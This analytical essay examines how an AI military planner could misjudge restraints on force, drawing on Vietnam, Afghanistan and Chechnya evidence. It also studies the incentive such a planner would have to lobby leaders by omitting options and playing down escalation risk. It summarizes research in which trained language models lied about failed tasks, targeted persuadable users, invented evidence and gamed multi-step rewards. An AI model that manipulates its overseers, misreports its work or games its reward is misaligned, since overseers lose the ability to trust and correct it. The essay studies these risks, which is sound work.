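Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). Anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. With three equally good options and an estimation error of one unit, the expected shortfall is 0.85 units.

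The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced the mistake to the simulation. When the true values of the three options lie one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 units rather than the 0.22 first reported. The decision-maker still picks the right option 73 percent of the time, so a good choice can come with a badly inflated estimate.

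The curse affects permitted plans too, so it does not always bias the comparison against a restraint. It does when lifting the restraint adds more untried plans. If the planner considers five new permitted plans, all equal to the current one, the best appears 0.116 better. Adding five equally good forbidden plans raises that apparent gain to about 0.154. The planner would attribute the extra 0.038 to lifting the restraint, although lifting it gained nothing. The distortion grows if estimates are less accurate for forbidden plans, as they probably are. Five forbidden plans with an error of 0.20 would produce an apparent gain of about 0.23.

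An AI planner can make this worse because its speed could let it compare a hundred alternatives, while a human staff might work out three or four. Even if all hundred were only as good as the current plan, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.25 better, with the original error of 0.10. That apparent gain is larger than the real gain of 0.18 in military success from lifting the strike limit in the earlier example.

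Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose past experience suggests that untried plans are as good as current ones on average, with true differences of about 0.05 either way. The planner should then keep only a fifth of each apparent gain, since 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2, so an apparent gain of 0.116 falls to about 0.023. But someone has to supply the prior belief, and if a developer assumes that more force usually works better, the corrected estimates will favor more force.

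### Bombing by score in South Vietnam

Historical evidence can test part of the officers' complaint if forces used more firepower in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to the places. Dell and Querubin found such a case in Vietnam War records (*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, 2017).

From July 1969, American advisers working with South Vietnamese officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A mainframe computer sorted most of the answers into 19 groups. For each group, it gave five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), equal odds and updated those odds with every answer. It then used the odds to calculate an average score between 1 and 5 and rounded it to the nearest whole number, so 4.4999 became a 4, or B, and 4.5001 became a 5, or A. Fixed rules combined the rounded scores into a single security grade.

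Air Force planners used the grade, among other information, to allocate bombing missions. Dell and Querubin explain in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, that the planners saw only the rounded result. Two hamlets with almost identical answers could therefore get different grades and be treated differently. In the quarter after the computer issued the grades, the share of months with strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff than for those just above it, compared with an average of 28 percent.

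This comparison is close to random assignment, because hamlets on either side of a cutoff were similar beforehand. Scores from a 1969 trial, which the military computed but did not send to planners, had no effect on later bombing. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grade directly changed where ground troops or naval forces went.

The bombing strengthened the insurgency and weakened the South Vietnamese government in the same places. Compared with no strikes, the average level of bombing over the rest of the American war raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, against an average of 38 percent. It raised the chance that the Viet Cong's political cadres were active by 25 points. Attacks on local forces, officials and civilians became 9 points more likely, although that estimate is less certain. The chance that the government collected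 taxes regularly fell by 25 points, and access to primary school fell by 16 points.

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The cutoffs changed the long-run share of months with strikes by only 4.4 percentage points, and Dell and Querubin scaled the results up to the average share of 26 percent. Their standard errors give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 49 points for the effect on guerrilla squads. The advisers who reported on security might also have slanted their answers to make bombing look necessary or successful, but opinion surveys and the armed forces' own records show effects in the same direction.

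Recorded Viet Cong deaths also rose with the bombing. Those counts were notoriously unreliable and mixed civilians with fighters, but they were a standard Army measure of success. A planner judged by enemy deaths would have recorded progress in the places where the insurgency was gaining members.

### How the score brought more bombing

Small rounding differences in the scoring system had lasting effects. A hamlet just below a cutoff got the worse grade, and planners bombed it somewhat more often. Viet Cong activity there increased. At the end of the next quarter, the advisers reported the deterioration and the computer lowered the hamlet's score, which made further bombing more likely.

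The grade did not distinguish a hamlet that was insecure because the Viet Cong were strong from one that was insecure because American aircraft had bombed it. An AI planner that used the same records and had no term for backlash would find that dangerous hamlets received many strikes and stayed dangerous. It could easily conclude that there had been too few strikes. Dell and Querubin report that the military establishment made a similar argument when firepower did not end the war as fast as it had expected, claiming that firepower was effective but that the forces had not used enough of it.

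The planner might then blame the rules of engagement for limiting the strikes, but those rules were looser in practice than that suggests. They allowed troops to attack a village without warning if any fire came from its vicinity. Kinnard also asked his generals how well the forces had followed the rules in the period before the My Lai massacre became public in 1969. Only 19 percent said that units had followed them carefully throughout the chain of command, and 15 percent said that the rules had hardly entered into the daily conduct of the war. A planner that assumes every unit obeyed a written rule will overstate how much the rule limited operations.

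### The Army and Marine regions

Dell and Querubin also compared two ways of fighting. The Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the one next to it. The Army relied on heavy firepower and search-and-destroy raids. The Marines placed small units in villages, worked with local security forces and built schools and clinics.

Hamlets just inside the Marine region were less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and suffered fewer attacks than hamlets just across the boundary. People on the Marine side were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. They also expressed more confidence in the South Vietnamese government and its forces.

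This comparison is less convincing than the one based on rounding. It covers about 300 hamlets near a single boundary, and the opinion surveys reached so few of them that Dell and Querubin had to compare places up to 100 kilometers away. The Viet Cong's political organization was about as active on both sides. The two services rotated their officers differently, and Dell and Querubin say they cannot rule out that such differences are part of the explanation. But the services' recruits had similar test scores, and Viet Cong attacks were similar on both sides before the Marines arrived, so the difference in strategy is a likely cause.

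Dell and Querubin say their bombing estimates apply to places that planners bombed only because of a lower grade, usually without detailed intelligence. Planners would have bombed targets they knew were valuable whatever the grade, so the study cannot measure what those strikes achieved. They also leave open whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

The study's most important limit as a test of the officers' complaint is that it covers hamlets in South Vietnam, where American forces dropped four times the tonnage that they dropped on the North. Johnson's best-known restraints protected the North, Laos and Cambodia. The study counts heavily against the general belief that more force brings more success, which a planner might apply to any restraint, but it cannot show what would have happened if Johnson had lifted the restraints that protected the North.

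### Fewer air strikes in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, told his troops to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to die. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) reproduces parts of his directive. McChrystal accepted that restricting fire "entails risk to our troops," but argued that turning Afghans against them would create far greater risks.

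A general set this limit for military reasons, so it was not a political restraint. It is still useful evidence, because a planner with a poor model would evaluate both kinds of limit in the same way. Such a planner would count the canceled air strikes as a loss and leave out whatever the forces gained from better relations with Afghans.

The directive appears to have changed how the troops behaved. NATO forces had killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per combat incident, and that rate fell to 0.02. The decline began in late May, when the command first stressed the problem and before McChrystal signed the directive.

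It is harder to establish whether the change helped the war effort. In April 2010 a NATO team reported that after coalition forces killed civilians, attacks on those forces rose and stayed higher for fourteen weeks. Civilian deaths caused by the Taliban also led to more attacks, but the effect was much smaller. Felter led the advisory group whose members did this study, so his article is not an independent check on it. Condra and colleagues (2010), whose work Dell and Querubin summarize, found a link in Afghanistan that lasted between six weeks and six months. They found no link over that period in Iraq, where Felter and Shapiro report an increase lasting only a week or two. A planner that applied the Afghan figure to Iraq would have overstated the benefit of restraint.

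Many soldiers made the same complaint as the Vietnam officers. A British sergeant in Helmand told a reporter, "Our hands are tied." An American Ranger described a platoon that came under fire from a thick-walled compound and had one man seriously wounded. The platoon's own weapons could not stop the fire, so it asked for a helicopter missile, but its superiors refused and ordered it to withdraw. Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that the restrictions also protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to the rise in total civilian deaths that year. The Taliban caused most of those deaths.

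Christopher Kolenda commanded troops in Afghanistan and later advised three commanders of the NATO force. In *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* (2016), he disputes the claim that protecting civilians led to more American deaths. He reports that the normalized rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive on civilian casualties. He attributes a large spike around 2009 to newly arrived troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds.

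His explanation of the spike is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it. McChrystal's directive and the extra troops arrived at about the same time, and comparing 2006 with 2012 leaves out the year when the directive was in force. After General David Petraeus took command in the summer of 2010, he removed restrictions that lower commanders had added on their own. American deaths per deployed soldier in ground fighting fell by 26 percent from 2010 to 2011. A critic of the original directive could cite that fall as evidence that the restrictions had caused soldiers' deaths. But Petraeus also tightened the rules on air and artillery strikes except in self-defense, and international forces killed 41 percent fewer civilians in 2012 than in 2010. So many things changed at once that these figures don't prove either side right.

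Evidence from Afghanistan indicates that killing civilians probably led to more attacks on coalition forces, so a model that leaves this out will overstate the military harm from limiting air strikes. The limit also put some soldiers in greater danger, and an honest report would have to include that danger even if the campaign as a whole benefited.

### Shelling in Chechnya

Harsh force does not always backfire. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with villages it had not. According to Dell and Querubin's summary, insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages. Lyall argued that the choice of villages was close to random because the soldiers often fired at random intervals and were often drunk.

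If Lyall is right, a model fitted to the Vietnamese hamlets would have predicted the wrong direction of change in Chechnya. Developers therefore cannot correct for omitted harm by applying the same backlash penalty to every war. They would need to know which conditions make people join an insurgency after an attack and which make them stop helping it, and two studies of two wars are not enough to show that.

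Lyall's finding also doesn't make the shelling acceptable. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids indiscriminate attacks on populated areas, whatever their effect on the insurgency. Even if a planner correctly reported that a legal limit reduced its military score, the forces would still have to obey the limit.

### Would unlimited bombing of the North have worked?

Admiral Sharp wanted to bomb a state with ports, railways and power plants, and evidence about hamlets in the South is barely relevant to that. His case has strengths. Johnson increased the bombing gradually, which gave North Vietnam time to build up its air defenses and disperse its fuel. A sudden attack in early 1965 would have met much weaker defenses. Johnson also left the port of Haiphong open to foreign supplies, and President Richard Nixon did not mine it until May 1972. After the Christmas bombing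 that December, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement within weeks.

Robert Pape, a political scientist, explains the results of 1972 differently in *Bombing to Win* (1996). By then North Vietnam had moved from guerrilla war to a conventional invasion of the South, with tanks and heavy guns that needed a steady flow of fuel and ammunition. Bombing could stop such an army. In the Johnson years, Communist forces in the South needed few supplies from outside, so even much heavier bombing would have had little to cut off.

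In *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), the air power historian Mark Clodfelter also stresses the change in how the North fought, and he adds a political explanation. Nixon had improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, so he could bomb more freely, and he was asking for much less than Johnson had. The agreement of January 1973 allowed North Vietnamese troops to remain in the South. Its main terms were close to a draft the negotiators had reached the previous October, before the December bombing.

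A defender of Sharp could reply that an all-out attack in 1965 would have aimed at the will of Hanoi's leaders, however few supplies their forces in the South needed. That is possible, but the 1972 campaign cannot confirm it, because the restraints on bombing, the enemy's way of fighting, China's attitude and the American demands all changed between the two campaigns. A planner that used 1972 to estimate the effect of unlimited bombing in 1965 would be attributing the combined effect of all four changes to the change in restraints alone.

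Sharp was very probably right that earlier and heavier bombing would have done more damage. His claim that it would have won the war is unproven, and Pape and Clodfelter give good reasons to doubt it. They cannot disprove it, because nobody bombed North Vietnam without limits in 1965. No one can now find out whether China would have stayed out of the war, either.

### Which claims can anyone test?

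Claims about restraints are easiest to test when they concern local effects that many places experienced to different degrees, such as whether strikes near a village bring the insurgents more recruits or whether civilian deaths reduce the flow of tips. Researchers also need the differences between places to have a cause unrelated to how the war was going in each, such as a rounding rule. When a commander changes the rules for a whole country at once, as McChrystal did, researchers can still compare before and after, but anything else that changed at the same time may explain the result.

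Claims about a restraint that covered a whole war are much harder to test. Johnson forbade an invasion of North Vietnam, so we can't observe how the war would have gone if he had allowed one. A planner can simulate that war thousands of times, but every run uses the same assumptions about how Hanoi and Beijing would react. If 90 percent of the runs end in victory, that figure only shows what the assumptions imply. More runs would make the figure more precise, but no better as evidence about the war.

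Even so, planners can break an untestable claim into parts and check some of them. "The ban on ground operations in Laos lost the war" combines four narrower claims. The first is that the enemy moved a certain tonnage along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, which intelligence can estimate. The second is that American troops could have blocked most of it, which the record of similar operations might inform. The third is that the enemy could not have fought on without those supplies, and the fourth is that China would not have responded. A confident statement that the ban lost the war leaves out how likely each of these is. If the planner gave each a probability of 0.7, given that the earlier ones held, the whole claim would have a probability of only about 0.24.

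Claims that nobody can test still influence leaders. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, because at a minimum it would weaken "the charge that we did not do all that we could have done." A leader who keeps a restraint and then loses cannot refute that charge, and an AI planner's estimate of what unlimited force would have achieved would give critics a number to support it.

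## When a planner gains by pressing leaders to lift a restraint

A report that falsely blames a restraint does the most harm when it persuades a leader to lift one that was working. Developers can unintentionally give a planner an incentive to write such reports through the way they score it.

### Three conditions for lobbying

A planner gains by lobbying leaders to lift a restraint only if its score depends on what happens after they decide, they have the power to change the restraint, what it tells them affects their decision, and lifting the restraint would raise its score. For a planner scored on military success alone, the last condition holds for any restraint that stops it from choosing a higher-scoring plan.

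Some systems clearly don't meet these conditions. The Army Cyber Institute's simulated squad earned its score over as many as 5,000 decisions, but nobody in the simulation could change its orders, so complaining could not have raised its score. A planner whose output goes only to a supply office is unlikely to persuade a president. The conditions are easiest to meet in a long war, when a planner reports regularly to people who advise the principal and the principal reviews the limits every few months.

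### A two-period example

In the strike example, military success was 0.32 under the limit and 0.50 without it, and the principal lost 0.45 if the limit was lifted. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the campaign runs for two equal periods and the principal reconsiders the limit between them. If the planner sends a plain report, there is a 10 percent chance that the principal lifts the limit. The planner could instead press the principal by leaving out the best permitted plan and playing down the risk of escalation. Preparing that case takes effort away from current operations and lowers military success by 0.02, but it raises the chance that the limit is lifted to 40 percent.

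| Planner's report | Success in period 1 | Expected success in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.32 | 0.338 | 0.658 |
| Pressing | 0.30 | 0.392 | 0.692 |

A planner scored only on the first period loses 0.02 by pressing, so it stays silent. A planner scored on both periods gains

0.30 × 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.034.

The principal loses 0.02 of military success, plus 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 on average because the limit is more likely to be lifted. The planner's score leaves out the 0.135, so the planner would press just as hard if lifting the limit helped the principal. Its pressure is therefore no evidence about whether the limit is wise.

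Here, the planner gains by pressing if doing so raises the chance that leaders will lift the limit by more than about 11 percentage points (0.02 ÷ 0.18). This threshold is lower in a longer war. It would be just over one point if ten periods followed the decision and the limit stayed lifted. Developers often give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, which weakens the incentive to press. In the two-period case, the incentive would disappear only if they counted the second period at less than 37 percent of its value.

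A hard constraint doesn't remove the incentive to press, because the planner can keep every strike within the limit while pressing the principal to raise it. A shared goal removes the incentive if developers have estimated escalation harm correctly, because lifting the limit would then add nothing to the planner's score. If they entered only a third of the true harm, the planner would expect lifting the limit to add about 0.053 per period, which is enough to justify pressing over three periods but not over two.

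### The incentive as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to find such incentives before anyone trains a system. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and connect the system's decision to its score. For the planner, the important chain is:

planner's report → leader's view of the restraint → limit in the next period → planner's score

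An *instrumental control incentive* exists when a system can change its expected score by influencing an intermediate variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision, through that variable, to the score. The leader's view and the next limit both lie on the chain above. Each of its three arrows corresponds to one of the conditions for lobbying, and removing any arrow removes the incentive.

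Their own example is a system that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. It can get more clicks by changing users' opinions, for instance by showing them posts that stir strong emotions. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions. Developers could similarly score a planner on a simulated war in which the limit stays where the principal first set it, whatever the principal decides later. The planner would then gain nothing from getting the limit lifted, but it would also have no reason to prepare for a change that the principal made for other reasons.

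The diagram can't measure how strong an incentive is. It also can't distinguish lobbying from honest reporting, because an accurate estimate of the supplies moving through Laos would affect the leader's view too. Eliminating that effect completely would require that nobody read the reports.

### How training can produce lobbying without intent

Training can teach a planner to press leaders to lift a limit even if the planner does not intend to influence anyone. During reinforcement learning, some early reports will happen to describe a limit in stronger terms or omit a good permitted plan. If simulated leaders lift the limit more often after those reports, the planner's later scores will be higher on average, and training will favor such reports.

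Developers might instead reward plans that officers or leaders approve. After a failure, those officers or leaders may prefer a report that attributes it to the restraint over one that attributes it to their staff's poor information about targets. Training could then teach the planner to make that excuse, even if its score covered only one period.

A planner can also have an incentive that it never discovers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes whether an incentive exists, whether training reveals it to the learner and whether the learner acts on it. If the simulated leaders never lifted a limit during training, the planner could not learn that complaining can get limits lifted. Its good behavior in training would then be poor evidence about what it would learn from real leaders who sometimes lift limits after complaints.

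In 2024 two groups studied systems that can change the people who judge them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues analyzed the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, a recommender loses 100 points the first time it shows a user conspiracy theories, because he dislikes them. The exposure changes his preferences, and each later showing earns 100 points. Over more than two steps, the system scores highest by changing his preferences. They prove for a simple class of cases that if influence leads to a higher long-run average reward, it becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead.

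Their work also shows a weakness in the shared goal. Developers might have the principal rate each result instead of writing down a formula for what the principal values. If the planner persuaded the principal that escalation was only half as harmful as it is, the principal would choose an intensity of about 5.7 and rate the result at 0.29, up from 0.20, though its true value would fall to 0.16. A planner scored on those ratings would gain by making the principal less worried about escalation.

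Scoring the planner on the leader's original preferences is also a problem, because the leader may later have good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious goal allows only behavior that the person would prefer to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to hold. That rule could forbid even an accurate report on a restraint.

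In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the lies stopped, but the model more often steered users away from booking.

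In another task, only 2 percent of the users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize those users and gave such advice only to them. A planner could similarly learn to press only leaders who tend to give in, and a test with skeptical officers would not reveal this. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a planner's stated reasons might not reveal the lobbying either.

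These experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the experiments don't show that a model would learn to carry out a long campaign of persuasion.

### Training models to persuade

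Since then, several groups have trained models directly on persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to train a model that predicts how much each reply will change a listener's belief. Rewarding a chatbot according to those predictions could make it substantially more persuasive. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model trained against one simulated listener also became better at persuading other listener models. A planner that learned to press one simulated leader might therefore succeed with others, although neither study involved heads of government.

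Persuasion training can also make a model less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win simulated elections and found that a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The models produced disinformation even when told to stay truthful.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The researchers' models played the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and another model played the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had invented any. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three exchanges.

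When a stubborn juror started at a 10 percent probability of conviction, the smaller of the two main models moved that figure by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterward. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also coerced the juror more often, for example by urging it to update its belief. They invented more claims in house sales and nutrition advice too, although they had not trained on either.

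The smaller model used false information in 73 percent of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against a stubborn one. If the same pattern held for planners, those trained against leaders firmly committed to a restraint would produce the least truthful reports.

In 8,800 simulated conversations about 100 test cases, the strategies most closely associated with a change in the juror's view included logical argument as well as misrepresentation, coercion and false information. The reward did not depend on whether the method was honest. Not all the invented claims were deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false, which supports the point that harmful persuasion doesn't require intent.

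Wei and colleagues' best remedy combined guidance on acceptable persuasion, a few honest examples and a penalty for misconduct. Training the models only to detect invented claims did not reliably help. A penalty would be harder to apply to a planner, because a report that leaves out the best permitted plan may contain no false statement for a checker to find. Another weakness of the experiments is that the same model acted as the juror and identified the misconduct, so anything it tended to miss could have affected both results.

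### Would a real leader be persuaded?

AI systems can change real people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first posted in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI systems changed people's views by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and competed for cash prizes.

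The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. A planner that could write a long, detailed case against a restraint overnight would have the same advantage over an official who has to answer it by morning.

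Unlike a survey participant, a president has advisers who can check claims and bears responsibility for the result. The AI systems' advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. But a leader could sign the order the next day, before the effect fades.

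These results also measure shifts on an attitude scale, not changes in the probability of a decision, so they don't establish whether a planner could reach the 11-point threshold in the two-period example. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that an AI planner would be a weak advocate.

### Discounting a known bias

A leader who knows that a planner favors more force could try to correct for that bias. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed how well this can work. Their model concerns *cheap talk*, in which an adviser can send any message without penalty. As *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) explains, the adviser also cannot commit in advance to a way of reporting.

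In the simplest version, the adviser knows the level of force, θ, that would serve the leader best. The leader knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the leader chooses level *a*, the leader's loss is (a − θ)² and the adviser's loss is (a − θ − b)². The adviser therefore always prefers a level higher than θ by the bias, *b*, which both know.

The leader can't simply subtract the bias. If the leader took 0.1 off every figure, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.2 to the true figure. The leader would then subtract 0.2, and the adviser would add 0.3. No exact figure can be believed, but broad categories such as "a little force" and "a lot" can be, provided that an adviser at the border between two categories gains nothing by choosing the higher one. This condition makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. For N categories to fit between 0 and 1,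 the extra widths must add up to less than 1:

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The table gives the largest number of messages that the leader can usefully distinguish.

| Bias (b) | Distinguishable messages | What the leader can learn about θ | Leader's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Five | Whether it lies in 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64 or 0.64–1 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | Two | Whether it lies in 0–0.30 or 0.30–1 | 0.031 |
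| 0.25 or more | None | Nothing | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the leader responds to "a little" with 0.15 and to "a lot" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If θ is exactly 0.30, the adviser would prefer a response of 0.40, which is equally far from both. The leader judges correctly on average but loses the detail that an unbiased adviser could supply. Advice to use little force is the most precise, because the lowest category is the narrowest.

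A planner scored only on military success has preferences too far from the principal's for cheap talk to help. In the strike example, the planner's best intensity is 10 and the principal's is 4, a gap of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner would also favor lifting the limit however great the danger of escalation. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves for a related model that cheap talk conveys nothing when every type of sender wants the same response. A principal should therefore give no weight to such a planner's unsupported opinion that the limit should be lifted. The planner's factual claims can still be useful if the staff can check them, as they could check an estimate of supplies against aerial photographs.

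*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that a biased adviser's advice can keep some value, however large the bias, if the leader can make credible threats. But a threat of later punishment has no effect on a planner scored on only one period. Developers who used such threats would have to make the planner weigh later periods again, which is what gives it a reason to lobby.

Leaders could also consult several planners with different biases. According to *Deception-As-Defense Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this can reveal all the information when the question has several dimensions, even if the biases are large. But adding an adviser doesn't always make the others more open. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), where advisers choose whether to disclose what they know, the effect depends on the costs.

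### When the leader does not know the bias

Crawford and Sobel's result assumes that the leader knows the adviser's bias. President Johnson could guess an admiral's leanings from his service and his past advice. A planner's bias depends on its scoring and training data, which a leader will probably never see, and could change with a software update. The bias may also depend on who is reading. The model that targeted 2 percent of its users behaved well with everyone else, so the bias that staff measured in tests with officers might not match the planner's bias when it advises the president.

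A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that lifting a restraint would be right in 20 percent of cases. An honest planner recommends lifting it only in those cases, while a biased planner always recommends it. If the leader gives each kind of planner a probability of one half, a recommendation to lift the restraint is right with a probability of

0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 1/3.

If the leader is 90 percent sure that the planner is honest, the probability is 71 percent. The same recommendation could therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on how sure the leader is of the planner's honesty, and the leader has little evidence for judging that.

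Discounting the planner's advice also has a downside when the planner is honest. If the restraint is a mistake, an honest planner will recommend lifting it, but a leader who thinks the planner is equally likely to be honest or biased will conclude that the recommendation is probably wrong. The leader may then keep a restraint that causes deaths and brings no political benefit. In this example, the leader can fully trust only advice to keep the restraint, because a biased planner would never give it.

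### Would scoring one period solve the problem?

Developers might avoid this problem by scoring the planner on a single period. That works in the two-period example, because pressing then loses 0.02 and gains nothing. An experiment also supports the idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model to write tests for a computer program and then write the program. When training scored both steps together, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its later programs could easily pass. When each step earned only its own reward, the model wrote better tests and its programs did better on separate tests. A planner that loosens its own limits to improve its later score would behave much like the model trained on both steps together.

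However, a campaign planner scored on one period would tend to avoid early losses, even though good campaigns often accept them for a later advantage. The method in *MONA* addresses this by having an overseer rate each step on its future usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system can still gain by misleading the overseer, since the rating arrives within the same step. If the overseers were officers who already believed that political limits lose wars, the planner could earn high ratings by agreeing with them.

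The incentive can return in other ways. In another experiment, the researchers rated each step by letting a fixed copy of the model continue the task and scoring the result. The system learned to exploit that forecast. If an overseer rated a planner's report by simulating the rest of the war, including a leader who might lift the limit, persuasive complaints about the limit would again earn points. The same could happen if developers trained the planner on single periods but kept whichever version won most often over whole campaigns.

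The length of a period matters too. If a period lasts three months and a president can lift a limit in a week, the planner can benefit from the change within the same period. A short horizon can also leave out the later harm of influencing people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that offers clickbait because it doesn't count the user's later loss of trust. A planner scored over one period would likewise ignore the later damage to its credibility from a false alarm.

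### Would scoring accuracy solve it?

Another reply is to reward the planner only for accurate forecasts, not for military success. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its true belief. One such rule penalizes the forecaster by the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast doesn't affect events, a planner scored this way lowers its expected score by exaggerating how much a restraint hinders operations.

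Leaders ask for forecasts because they intend to act on them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can affect the outcome, forecasters can generally get a better expected score by reporting something other than what they believe.

The problem is especially clear when a planner gives separate forecasts for keeping and lifting a limit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes scoring such forecasts after seeing which action the principal took and what followed. Suppose a campaign has a 50 percent chance of success under the limit and a 90 percent chance without it, and the principal will lift the limit only if the first figure is below 30 percent. If the planner reports both figures honestly, the limit stays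 and the planner's expected penalty is 0.25. If it falsely reports 20 percent for the limited campaign, the principal lifts the limit, so the developers can't test that forecast. They can score only the honest 90 percent forecast, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

This incentive favors whichever course is easier to predict, so it could also lead a planner to defend a restraint. If a limited campaign were almost certain to fail and an unlimited one were equally likely to succeed or fail, the planner would score better by keeping the limit in place. Scoring planners on accuracy therefore removes the built-in preference for more force but still leaves them a reason to influence the leader.

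Other scoring rules may reduce the problem. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate events. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for forecasts with two possible outcomes and limited influence, some rules bring the report with the best expected score as close as desired to a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, such as the many ways a war can end.

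Developers could also score the planner only on questions that its reports can't affect, such as how many tons of supplies crossed a border last month. An ordinary proper scoring rule would then reward honest answers. This method would cover the planner's report of what the principal gives up in supplies or targets by keeping a restraint, but not its forecast of what would happen if the principal lifted the restraint.

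## How officers pressed civilian leaders, and how far the comparison reaches

American officers have pressed presidents over limits on force, both publicly and privately, and have sometimes succeeded. Much of this was legitimate, because the law gives officers several ways to object to such limits.

### The proper channel

Commanders can ask for changes to the rules of engagement. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, the American armed forces start from standing rules that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs signs. Each regional headquarters adapts them, and lower headquarters may adapt them again, through as many as nine levels. A commander who finds a rule too tight can request "supplemental measures," such as permission to use a weapon that higher headquarters normally controls.

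The rules combine national policy, local military conditions and the law of war. A president can change the policy and a commander can respond to new conditions, but neither can waive the law. An AI planner that put every limit in one list, noting how much each hinders the operation, could make a legal ban look like a policy the president can change.

Senior officers also owe leaders frank advice. Under federal law, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the president's principal military adviser, and the other chiefs may submit their own views if they disagree. Any of them may make recommendations to Congress after telling the Secretary of Defense.

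Officers can also object formally to an order they intend to obey. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Hit With Rare Pushback From Top Military Brass* relays a Washington Post report from August 2026 about orders to extend deployments for the war with Iran. The Navy's top admiral and the European, Pacific and Southern Commands reportedly answered with a "non-concur," meaning they disagreed but would comply. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "fake news." If it is accurate, these officers were asking for a smaller commitment because the war was leaving too few forces for other threats.

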